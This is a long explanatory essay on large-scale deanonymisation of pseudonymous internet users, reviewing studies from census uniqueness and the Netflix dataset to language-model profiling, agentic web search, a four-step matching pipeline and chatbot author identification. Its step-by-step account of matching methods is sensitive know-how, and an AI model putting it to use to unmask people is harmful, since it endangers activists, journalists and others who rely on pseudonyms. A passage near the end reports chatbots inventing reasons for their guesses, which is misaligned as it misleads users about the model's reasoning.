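# Will pseudonymous internet use end? Large-scale deanonymisation and the arguments for and against

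## What pseudonymity protects and why some expect it to end

Pseudonymity means acting online under a lasting name that the public cannot connect to one's legal identity. For example, someone might post on the discussion site Reddit for ten years under one invented username. Other members recognise the name, remember its past posts and decide how far to trust its owner, without knowing who the owner is. Anonymity means acting with no lasting name, so that nobody can tie one act to another, as when a visitor leaves a single unsigned comment on a news page. People who argue about "online anonymity" often have pseudonymous accounts in mind.

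Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) observe in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* that ongoing use of one pseudonym lets its holder build a reputation. But it also links everything written under that name, so a single identifying slip can expose who wrote all of it. Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, a guide for engineers, list what makes a pseudonym stronger: linking less personal data to it, using it less often and in fewer settings, and choosing new names for new actions. Anyone who followed that advice fully would end up anonymous, with no reputation.

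Both works also treat hiding as relative to an observer. A person is hidden among the people a particular observer cannot tell apart, and that group may be much smaller for an observer with different information. For example, a username can hide its owner from other forum members while the company running the forum has the owner's email address.

Many people depend on the partial protection of a pseudonym. The Belfer Center's *Why Online Anonymity Matters* lists activists, journalists, researchers, queer people and sex workers among those harmed when online anonymity is removed. The threat to them is deanonymisation, which means linking a pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account of the same person.

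### Where a pseudonym can fail

The most visible weakness of pseudonymity is what the user writes. Someone who reads a few years of posts can often work out the user's age, city and line of work, a step called attribute inference, and may then find the one person who fits. Users can also be identified by their writing style, whatever their posts are about, which is called stylometry.

Internet providers and web servers can also log every visit to a website. Cooper and colleagues describe fingerprinting, in which an observer recognises a device from the combination of small technical details that it transmits. A 2014 essay in American Scientist cites the list of fonts available to a browser as one such detail, and reports that a few companies use these details to follow people from site to site. Its author also reckoned that a week of his browsing history was as surely unique to him as his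 fingerprints.

Many services ask for an email address or phone number at sign-up, and some insist on real names, according to *Anonymity and identity shielding*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. A service that lets members display any name they like may still hold their legal name or a scanned identity document. Privacy Guides' *Real Name Policies* (2025) argues that this can expose users to much the same risks as requiring them to display their real names, because a legal name links to a person's records back to birth.

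Posting and browsing under a pseudonym expose people in different ways. Posts are public, so anyone can study them, including a stranger with a grudge. Someone who only reads leaves logs instead of text, and only those who hold the logs, or can buy, steal or legally demand them, can use them. The reader's pseudonym may even be one they never chose, such as a device fingerprint. Each activity also needs its own precautions. Someone who hides their network address can still be identified by an anecdote they post, and careful wording does not keep a person's browsing out of the logs.

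### Practical obscurity and micro-data

Pseudonymous posters get much of their protection from practical obscurity, which means that information about them is public but takes too much work to find and combine. The phrase has been in American case law since 1989, when the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted records scattered across courthouses with a computerised summary in one place. Online, the scattered records are mostly micro-data, small facts that identify a person only in combination. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studies how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can match accounts to people. Its examples of micro-data include giving a particular film five stars, living in Texas, and never capitalising sentences.

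Small facts about a person can combine to identify them. A fact that is true of half the population halves the candidate pool, the set of people among whom an attacker is looking. Twenty-eight such halvings are enough to reduce 248 million people, the population of the United States in 1990, to one. Rarer facts narrow the pool further, and living in a particular town of 25,000 people is worth about thirteen halvings. The halvings add up this way only if the facts are independent. Someone who mentions both a town and its football team reveals little more than the town.

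An attacker who narrows the pool to one person may still have the wrong one, so researchers measure both precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct. Recall is the share of targeted people in the candidate pool whom the attacker correctly identifies. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of targeted accounts that have any true match in the pool.

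Suppose an attacker targets 1,000 pseudonymous accounts and looks for their owners in a public directory of professionals. In one case the directory lists 500 of the owners, and in another it lists only 50. In both cases the attacker correctly identifies 40% of the listed owners and wrongly names somebody for 10% of the accounts whose owners are not listed.

| | 500 owners in the directory | 50 owners in the directory |
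|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 5% |
| Correct guesses | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong guesses | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 80% | 17% |
| Recall | 40% | 40% |

The attacker is equally skilled in both columns, but in the second, more than four in five identifications are wrong. An attacker can usually make fewer wrong guesses by answering only when very confident, though this lowers recall.

### How few facts it takes

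Researchers knew well before language models that a few facts can identify a person. The best-known figure comes from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, whose *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) used summaries of the 1990 census to estimate that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode), sex and full date of birth. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, the voter list covered five ZIP codes, two sexes and about a hundred years of birthdays, which gives 365,000 possible combinations for only 54,805 voters. Sweeney had bought that list, with names and addresses, for twenty dollars. States also collected hospital records and often passed them on without names but with the same three facts, so anyone with both files could match names to diagnoses.

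Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the exercise on the 2000 census and got 63% rather than 87%. Sweeney's own estimate fell to 53% when she used the town instead of the ZIP code, and to 18% when she used the county. To identify someone who is unique, an attacker also needs a list with names on it. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports a test that Sweeney's team ran on volunteers in a DNA research project. About 579 of them had given all three facts, and the team named 241, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames and variants of first names, which is a precision of 97%. The 42% is not quite recall, because nobody knows how many of the 579 appeared in the public records.

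Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that facts other than demographic ones can identify people. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an attacker would have to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their method scored every record against the ratings the attacker knew and gave more weight to obscure films, because a rating for a blockbuster does little to distinguish one subscriber from another. It declared a match only if the best record scored well above the second best.

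Eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, with dates up to two weeks out, were enough to single out 99% of the records in Netflix's published dataset. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so a search for someone who wasn't in the dataset could have returned a false match. To test for this, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the search again, and with high probability the method correctly reported that the target was missing.

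People often remember the study for linking Netflix records to public profiles on the film database IMDb, but that part was much smaller. IMDb's terms restricted automated collection, so the researchers tried only a few dozen users. They found two strong matches, had no independent way to confirm either, and called the exercise a proof of concept that implied nothing about what share of IMDb users an attacker could find. The 99% figure therefore applies to an attacker who already knows eight of the target's ratings, and the study did not measure how often a stranger would know that many.

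Movement is just as distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone location data for one and a half million people, recorded hourly and only as precisely as the carrier's antennas allowed. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. The problem persists in larger datasets. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts the risk at 22% or more, while a United Nations data centre treats 5% as the acceptable limit.

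Ordinary pseudonymous accounts still went on much as before, because all three lines of work began with tables. A voter list and a hospital file share columns, as do two sets of film ratings, so a computer can compare them row by row. A forum account is prose. It may contain a home town, a profession and a birthday, but these are spread over hundreds of posts about other things, and for a long time somebody had to read the posts to find them. The attacker then had to search for a named person who fitted, with no list that was sure to include one. Lermen and colleagues likewise argue that the older attacks needed either structured data or skilled investigators, whose hours went to high-value targets. They report that language models can now do both the reading and the searching cheaply, and conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users.

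### The forecast

In early 2026, a commenter discussing that study on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, reasoned from the Netflix result, by then almost twenty years old, that pseudonymous browsing would end soon, and certainly within their lifetime. The commenter suggested that the cause might be regulation, dragnet surveillance combined with deanonymisation, or all of these.

This passing forum remark sums up a view that many people hold, and each part of it corresponds to a way a pseudonym can fail. Cheap inference uses what people write. Dragnet surveillance, or bulk collection, gathers records from networks and devices on everyone, without prior suspicion, for later search. Regulation applies at sign-up, chiefly through age assurance, which covers any check of a user's age, from a face scan to an identity document. The combination should worry a pseudonymous user more than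 any one part, because named records from one source can serve as the pool of candidates for identifying someone in another.

People have made similar forecasts before. *Sun and Privacy*, a mailing-list post by Schneier (1999), relays a news report about a product launch that January, where Scott McNealy, then chief executive of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called consumer privacy a "red herring" and told reporters, "You have zero privacy anyway. Get over it." Pseudonymous forums carried on for decades afterwards. That is a weak reason to discount confident predictions, because McNealy was talking about consumer privacy in general and, in that report, named no mechanism that would end it. The 2026 forecast includes several mechanisms, each of which can be checked.

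People who disagree about whether pseudonymity will end are sometimes defending different claims. The strongest claim is that it will end for everyone, so that no amount of care will keep an account from being linked to its owner. One group of careful users who reliably stayed hidden would refute this. A more modest claim is that pseudonymity will end as a default. Today a person can pick a username, take no other precaution and expect to remain unknown. If this claim is right, that expectation will fail, and staying hidden will become a skill that demands more time and inconvenience than most people will accept. Evidence about typical, careless users bears directly on this claim but much less on the strongest one. The narrowest claim is that pseudonymity will end for some groups, such as people whose governments require identity checks or people who have written a great deal under one name,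 while others notice little change.

Critics of the forecast make three arguments. First, powerful actors could always unmask people through legal demands to providers, purchased records, informants, spyware and hired investigators, so cheap inference changes little for anyone they seriously want to find. Second, the experiments overstate the danger to careful users, because researchers can score a guess only when they already know who the person is, and most people whose identities they know had not been hiding. Third, defences and law can still protect pseudonymity, since users can change their habits, platforms and AI companies can make bulk matching harder, and legislators can accept proofs of age that reveal nothing else about the person.

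## The case from cheap inference: matching accounts by what people write

Lermen and colleagues claim that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. They base this on experiments in profiling posters and then matching them to real people or to other accounts. If the claim holds, it matters most for people who never thought of themselves as targets.

### From posts to a profile

Language models could do the first half of this work, attribute inference, well before 2026. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues showed that the models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from cues spread across several comments. The researchers asked only about a fixed list of traits, and somebody still had to collect the comments.

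Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, removed both limits with a system called AutoProfiler. It consists of four agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through a task over many steps. The researchers modelled the division of labour on how police profile offenders. A retriever fetches the account's posts in small batches. An extractor notes each personal detail, the evidence for it and a confidence score from one to five. A summariser merges the new details into the profile and resolves contradictions, and a strategist chooses the next step until no posts remain.

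AutoProfiler can infer personal details from slight cues. In the researchers' invented example, a mother tweets about a concert's set list, and a standard anonymisation tool masks a song title and her child's name. AutoProfiler still infers that she has a child, because she mentions breastfeeding, and that she may be Filipino, because she uses two informal words.

Du and colleagues compared their system, AutoProfiler, with the method of Staab's team on 300 invented users whose traits they knew. With both using GPT-4, AutoProfiler got 95% of occupations right against 74%, 88% of locations against 80%, and 81% of ages against 69%. They then ran it on 250 active Reddit accounts, which averaged more than 850 posts and comments each, and it inferred about 86 traits per user. Two of the researchers independently checked a sample of 1,000 traits and agreed with every one that AutoProfiler had scored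 four or five, which was 98% of the sample. The check could show only that the posts supported the traits, because nobody knew who the users were or whether they had told the truth. Profiling one Twitter account took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59. The researchers estimate that a person would take an hour and cost fifty times as much.

A profile of someone's traits does not necessarily identify them. Fewer than 5% of the Reddit users had posted an outright identifier, and those who wrote about the most sensitive matters tended to reveal fewer identifying details. Du and colleagues left a matching step out of AutoProfiler, partly on ethical grounds, but tried matching by hand for the ten users with the most identifying profiles. Filtering LinkedIn members by traits such as place and job left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender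 left only one candidate. The ten were the easiest targets among 250, so the exercise is evidence that matching can work but gives little indication of how often it would.

### An agent that searches the web

Lermen and colleagues automated the matching as well. They used 338 Hacker News users whose identities they could check through the LinkedIn links in the users' public profiles. A language model summarised what each user had written and removed direct identifiers such as names, personal websites and social media handles. It kept broader facts, including universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. An agent with web search then tried to name the person from this description.

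The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, a recall of 67%, and misnamed 25, which gives a precision of 90%. It declined to answer in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Two smaller Reddit groups gave weaker results. One consisted of 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names, which the researchers removed before the test. The agent found 13 of them and misnamed 5, a precision of 72%. The other consisted of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn page while asking strangers to comment on their CVs. The agent found only 9 of them and misnamed 1. The researchers attributed this low recall to many people discussing software work in general terms, without mentioning an employer or project that would set them apart. Everyone in these groups had identified themselves in public, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited Hacker News profiles were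 much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

Interviews released by the AI company Anthropic in December 2025 allowed a test of deanonymisation on people whose names had not been published. In the 1,250 transcripts, an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, and the interviewer had assured the largest group of participants that their words would not be attributed to them personally.

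*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) concentrated on the 125 scientists, because the interviewer had asked them to describe a recent project from first idea to final output. A language model picked out 24 transcripts that mentioned published work, and an agent searched the web for publications that fitted each description. The agent gave its highest confidence rating to matches for seven transcripts, and Li checked these by hand and accepted six. Some of the six matches were dissertations, which have one author and so identify the interviewee, while others were papers, which left the co-authors as candidates. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

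Being named could hurt these participants, who had criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their own technical skills and described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. When Li reported the findings, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Other teams have since repeated the exercise. Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct after comparing the transcripts with public profiles. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026) confirmed six identifications, but could not tell whether these were the same six people as Li's because neither team disclosed identities.

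Scientists are unusually exposed because they publish descriptions of their work. Most of the 1,250 interviewees had other jobs, and far fewer of them were identifiable. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's attack to the whole collection and kept 53 transcripts in which the attack had found one person or a small group. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used a stricter rule that required the same name to come up in at least three of four separate runs, which left 43 transcripts, or 3.4%. Neither team had a list of true identities to check its results against.

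So that they could check the answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves by name on a Reddit forum where members take questions. They tested 15 set-ups of newer models, and the best five each named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Much of the gap between that and 3.4% is probably because many of these people were journalists, film-makers or company founders with web pages about themselves, and because the model that wrote the interviews was told to include as many of their traits as would sound natural. The kind of public record mattered too. When only confident answers are counted, the agents found an average of 51% of professors and 6% of actors across all the set-ups. A professor's university, field and publications together tend to fit one person, while everyone in a film's cast has that film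 as a credit.

### Four steps to a match

An agent with open web access is hard to study because it produces only one pair of precision and recall figures for each group of targets, and nobody can separate the language model's contribution from the search engine's. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that works on a fixed candidate pool. Given two collections of accounts or profiles, it takes each person in one and either picks a match from the other or abstains. Its four steps are extract, search, reason and calibrate.

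In the extract step, a language model reads a user's posts and writes a short profile of details that could distinguish that person, such as a home city, profession, pet, political view or favourite game. A computer can compare these profiles, which it could not do with the raw comments.

The search step uses embeddings to cut the pool down to a shortlist. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Paediatric nurse" and "works on a children's ward" share no words, but their embeddings would be close. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If embeddings had only two numbers, the profiles (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score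 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

Such arithmetic takes almost no computing power, so a computer can rank tens of thousands of candidates for every target. The ranking is rough. In one of the Reddit tests, the true match ranked first for only about 60% of targets, though it was in the top 15 for about 80%.

In the reason step, a language model compares the target's profile with the shortlisted ones and picks the most likely match, or none. In two of the three tests, a stronger and more expensive model then re-examined only the chosen pair for each target, which kept the cost down.

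In the calibrate step, the system gives each proposed match a confidence score and drops those below a threshold that the attacker sets. In one test, the researchers replaced the scores with a tournament, in which a language model compared proposed matches two at a time and judged which was more plausible. The system then rated each proposed match on its results, much as chess players are rated. A tournament needs many targets at once, so it would suit someone unmasking people in bulk but not someone trying to identify a single person.

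Suppose an account on a general film forum has discussed an imaginary film, *The Salt Lantern*, and the search step has found three accounts on smaller forums that also mention it. None of the four accounts gave the film a score, so the extract step estimated one from the tone of each comment.

| Account | Estimated score | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 7 out of 10 | "The flooded library was stunning. Pity the dubbing wrecked the ending." |
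| Candidate A | 7 out of 10 | "Lovely photography." |
| Candidate B | 5 out of 10 | "Still thinking about that library filling with water. Why dub the last scene?" |
| Candidate C | 2 out of 10 | "I walked out during the library scene." |

A method that compares only titles and scores would choose A. A language model would choose B, because B and the target single out the same scene and make the same unusual complaint, while C remembers the library but hated it. A stronger model then reads everything B and the target have written, finds that both saw the film at a festival where the projector failed, and returns a confidence of 0.92. An attacker with a threshold of 0.90 would declare a match, but one with a threshold of 0.95 would not. With a real film, thousands of people might have noticed the same scene, so one shared title would seldom be enough to establish a match. Agreement on small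 points across several films would be much stronger evidence.

### Three tests with known answers

Lermen and colleagues tested the system on film talk of this kind. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in 2024 both in the site's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of comments as separate accounts. The profiles contained only film reviews. The system reconnected 8.5% of the users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99% precision. Recall depended heavily on how many films a user had mentioned in both sets of comments.

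| Films mentioned in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

These figures are far below the 99% that Narayanan and Shmatikov reached with eight Netflix ratings. Their attacker had scores and approximate dates, whereas people chatting about a film rarely give a score and may mention it again months later. Nearly half of the Reddit users also had only one film in common between the two halves of their data.

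People usually reveal more than their taste in films, and the two other tests used richer profiles. One started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts, after the researchers had removed direct identifiers from the Hacker News side. An employer or stalker who knows someone's name and wants to find their posts would search in this direction. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the 987 people, or about 445, and made four or five wrong matches. At 90% precision, it found 68% of people when there were 1,000 candidates and still found about 55% in the full pool.

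The remaining test used the Reddit histories of users who had been active for at least three years. The researchers divided each history into an earlier and a later part, and removed a year of comments in between so that the two parts would not discuss the same events. The system then had to match 5,000 earlier parts against 10,000 later ones, half of which belonged to users outside the 5,000. Linking an abandoned account to its owner's new one is much the same problem.

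The table gives recall in these two tests as the researchers added steps to the system. They ran the tournament only on the Reddit histories.

| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit over time, 90% precision | Reddit over time, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
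| With reasoning over the shortlist | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With the tournament | – | – | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The older method's near-zero figures are good evidence that a technique built for film ratings does not carry over to prose, but they don't measure how well a patient human would have done. In the LinkedIn test, the method compared people on 332 possible attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people.

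In the paper's abstract, Lermen and colleagues report a recall of up to 68% at 90% precision, but they do not say which test produced it. The closest results are 67.3% for Reddit histories and 68.3% for LinkedIn with only 1,000 candidates. The Reddit test is the likelier source, because it gave the best result on a full pool and because the abstract they wrote for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, which mentions only the LinkedIn and film tests, contains no such figure. If the 68% comes from the Reddit test, it does not mean that an attacker can name two-thirds of pseudonymous users, because the system in that test linked two parts of one Reddit account and named nobody.

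In all three tests, every target also had a true match in the pool. The team's estimates are lower and much rougher for cases where fewer targets have a match and for pools of millions.

The models may have identified some people from memorised training data, though this makes little difference to the person identified. Lermen and colleagues think that Reddit and Hacker News were probably both in the training data, but point out that more reasoning improved the results. At 99% precision, for example, a higher reasoning setting raised recall in the LinkedIn test from 36.0% to 45.1%. This suggests that memorisation does not fully explain the results, though it may have contributed. Wen and Li did find that memorisation contributed in their artificial interviews, where three models named 15% to 28% of the subjects without any web search.

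### The same clues at a lower price

Lermen and colleagues write that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues as the models, but that using them now costs less. Their paper compares the minutes an agent takes with the hours an investigator would need, but it reports no trial in which people worked on the same profiles. Some of the same researchers have since made such a comparison on a related task. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that agents answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost.

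An attacker also now needs less expertise. Ko and colleagues gave general-purpose agents the old Netflix problem, with pools of 1,000 subscribers and only plain-language instructions. When the attacker knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, with noise added, the agents did about as well as the purpose-built method, at 97% to 99%. With only two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 identified 79.2% of the subscribers, while the purpose-built method identified 56.0%, or 60.2% with a looser tolerance for dates. An agent running Claude 4.5 identified 53.3%, so the advantage depended on the model.

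The team also tested search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They picked 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and left out people who had searched for their own names. In 10 cases, a web-searching agent proposed an identity that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. Because they chose 40 promising histories from about 1.6 million, the result can't be used to estimate a rate for search users in general. But it extends the argument to people who search without posting, because a model can interpret their queries too.

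Lermen and colleagues conclude from their experiments that "Pseudonymity does not provide meaningful protection online." They advise anyone with a lasting username to assume that adversaries can link it to a real identity or to their other accounts, and add that the probability rises with each piece of micro-data the person posts. The film test supports the point about micro-data well, but it fits the sweeping conclusion badly. At 90% precision, the system failed to link about 97% of the users who had only one film in common between the two halves of their posts. The evidence comes much closer to supporting the conclusion for someone who has written for years about a job, a town and a set of hobbies.

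In a plain-language summary of their work, Lermen and colleagues suggest that users ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. If so, a language model probably could too, and the price of using one is falling. The researchers also doubt that AI companies can reliably block such use, because summarising profiles, computing embeddings and ranking candidates all look like ordinary work.

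The advice covers what people disclose, which is also what the system mainly relies on. A user who never mentions a city, an employer or a hobby may give the system very little to match, but their writing style might still help identify them. Lermen and colleagues leave combining content with stylometry to future work.

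## The case from writing style: naming an author from a paragraph

Most people who keep their city, employer and hobbies out of their posts still use words and punctuation in much the same way each time. Stylometry measures these habits, including sentence length, spacing around dashes, misspellings and, above all, the use of function words such as "of", "the" and "upon", which serve a grammatical purpose whatever the topic.

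A single writing habit reveals very little about who wrote a text. In a blog post about his research, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Arvind Narayanan, one of the two researchers behind the Netflix study, uses the example of "since" and "because". The two words are nearly interchangeable, but people use them in different proportions. Knowing a writer's proportion typically provides less than one bit of information, so it cuts the candidate pool by less than half. But small clues add up. Suppose one writer picks "since" 70% of the time and another picks it 30%. A single "since" favours the first writer by only 7 to 3, but five in a row do so by about 69 to 1, if each choice is independent.

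Researchers usually try to keep a text's topic from affecting the comparison. *Pseudpocalypse*, by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, explains why using the method's best-known success. In 1964 the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace compared 48 papers by Alexander Hamilton with 50 by James Madison, and concluded that Madison had written all twelve of the disputed *Federalist* papers. They ignored words like "war", whose frequency depends mostly on the topic, and used words like "upon", whose frequency depends on the writer's preference.

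A program that had only learned to recognise topics could do well in a test where each author sticks to one subject, but it would fail to link someone's posts about tax law under their own name to their posts about heavy metal under a pseudonym. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), a benchmark for programs that judge whether two texts share an author, therefore varies the genre and period of the texts. An attacker can still use the topic when it helps.

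### From a hundred authors to a hundred thousand

Rao and Rohatgi (2000), in *Can Pseudonymity Really Guarantee Privacy?*, applied the method to internet users. The two IBM researchers collected texts from a cryptography newsgroup, an engineering mailing list and a library of technical documents, and removed the headers and signatures. They then calculated how often each author used each function word, so that each author became a point in a space with one dimension per word. Some of these rates rise and fall together, so they used principal component analysis to replace them with uncorrelated measures, and kept about 50. Two pseudonyms of the same person should then lie close together.

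With about a hundred pseudonyms and a few thousand words for each, Rao and Rohatgi had a good chance of linking those that belonged to the same person. They thought people who wrote only short emails or newsgroup posts were not yet at risk.

*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested author identification with pools of about a hundred to 100,000 candidates. Earlier work had managed about 300. According to Dark Reading's *How Anonymous Are Your Online Posts?*, the researchers had an average of 20 posts per author. With 100,000 candidates, the program's first guess was right 20% of the time, and the right author was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. A random guess would be right once in 100,000 times.

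The researchers also let the program abstain when it was unsure, which raised precision from 20% to over 80% and halved recall. According to their explanation, quoted in Slashdot's *Anonymous Cowards, Deanonymized*, the program then named 10,000 of the 100,000 authors correctly, which implies fewer than 2,500 wrong names. However, every author in the test was in the pool, and the program would have made more mistakes for each success if some had been missing.

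*Occluded Oculus* (2026) cites the researcher Jacques Savoy, who concluded that attribution is less certain with shorter passages and becomes highly reliable at around 10,000 words. Few people would write that much in a workplace review or a forum comment.

### Chatbots that name the writer

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes pasting passages of her unpublished writing into chatbots and asking who wrote them. She gave them no list of candidates and no writing samples for comparison. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, named her for all five kinds of text she describes. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini did worse.

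| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft political column, 125 words | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| School progress report | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Film review | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Right | Wrong | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Right | Right | Not reported |

Piper tried to rule out leaks from her account. She turned off the chatbot's memory and used its incognito mode, and she got the same answer through the programming interface and on a friend's computer. Such leaks do happen. One reader who repeated the test at first got the names of other writers, most of whom appeared in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the preferences, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

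The topics of the texts may also have given Piper away. She has written about politics and education, and her application essay was about competitive debating, which she admits could have been a clue. Another reader suggested that Claude had learned from its training data that Piper likes this guessing game, and so named her whenever someone played it. Five passages all written by Piper cannot rule this out. When she pasted in a friend's messages from a private chat group, Claude named other members of the group, including Piper.

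*Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) provides better evidence against that explanation, because Stevens calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities. He wrote a new passage about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a sport he had hardly ever mentioned in public, and Claude reliably named him. He also posted the test on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI researchers, where replies were mixed. One person reported that Claude had identified the author of an unpublished story that was about 40% machine-written. Another reported four successes and four failures. The successes all seemed to depend on topics this person was known for, and the passages Claude failed to identify were in the same style as their public writing.

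Stevens tried again when Anthropic released Opus 4.8. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, he reports that the new model refused more often and never named him when it did guess. A commenter had one success and one failure with the same model. These informal tests show that chatbots can sometimes identify an author from their writing, but not how often, because people with striking results are more likely to post them and nobody fixed the number of attempts in advance.

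### Famous writers and familiar ones

Justis Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, argues that Piper's result is little evidence about anyone else. Piper is the best-known writer in a niche where many less famous people write in a similar way. A model that recognised the niche and guessed its most prominent member would identify Piper correctly but get nearly everybody else wrong, which would also explain why it named her as the author of a friend's message. Mills has blogged under his own name and kept a page on the blogging site Tumblr for more than ten years. When he gave Claude the full text of a recent post, accidentally including the title of his blog, it still couldn't name him.

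That was one writer and one post. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on 18,677 texts that were either private or so recent that the models could hardly have seen them in training. The models had no web access, candidate list or writing samples. The largest set was 15,136 confidential reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine learning conference in 2020. Only one member of the research team, who had helped to run the conference, had access to them. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

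Most of those reviewers are not famous, so Mills's objection is too strong as he puts it, but the study supports a narrower version, that a model can name only authors already familiar to it. Desai and colleagues asked each model, in separate queries, to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. The older Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 short stories by authors unfamiliar to it.

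On Reddit, too, Fable 5.2 identified prolific users more often. It gave the correct username for 31% of comments overall. This rose to 69% for users with more than 500 posts and comments over the previous year in the community where the comment appeared, and fell to 13% for those with 50 or fewer and 2% for those with none. Reddit displays the username next to each comment, so these guesses exposed nobody. The results suggest that a prolific user's second account could be linked to the first, but the researchers did not test pairs of accounts.

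People unfamiliar to a model are harder to identify, but perhaps not for long. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. More computation also helped Fable 5.2. On a small group of Reddit accounts that it rated as only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. On accounts it rated as unfamiliar, accuracy rose from zero to 8%. Mills says models might learn to identify arbitrary people within a month or two, or might take a decade.

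An attacker can also tell which guesses to trust. Fable 5.2 was right on 27% of the recent public texts. It gave a confidence of 25% or higher for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Unlike the 2012 experiment, this test included many writers the model did not know, so the precision here is a better guide to what an attacker would get.

### Style, topic and invented reasons

The study also helps show whether models recognise style or know who works on what. For each of 34 recent papers on language technology, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 a few keywords and asked it to name people who work on the topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked directly who wrote the paper, it was right 76% of the time. Topic therefore accounts for much of the success. Style does not explain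 all of the remaining gap, since a full paper also contains references and technical detail.

A text's content can help identify its author. Fable 5.2 named reviewers of journal articles 80% of the time when they cited their own work, and 17% of the time when they didn't. But style also matters, because accuracy fell when the researchers had another model reword texts to disguise their authors.

Asking the model how it knew does not settle the matter. Piper found that the models' reasons were often nonsense. Claude's stated reason for linking her to a film review was that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, famously love the film. She doubts that they do. ChatGPT claimed that an essay she wrote as a teenager was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. Piper thinks that the models pick up tics in the prose that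 they cannot describe, then make up an explanation to fit the answer.

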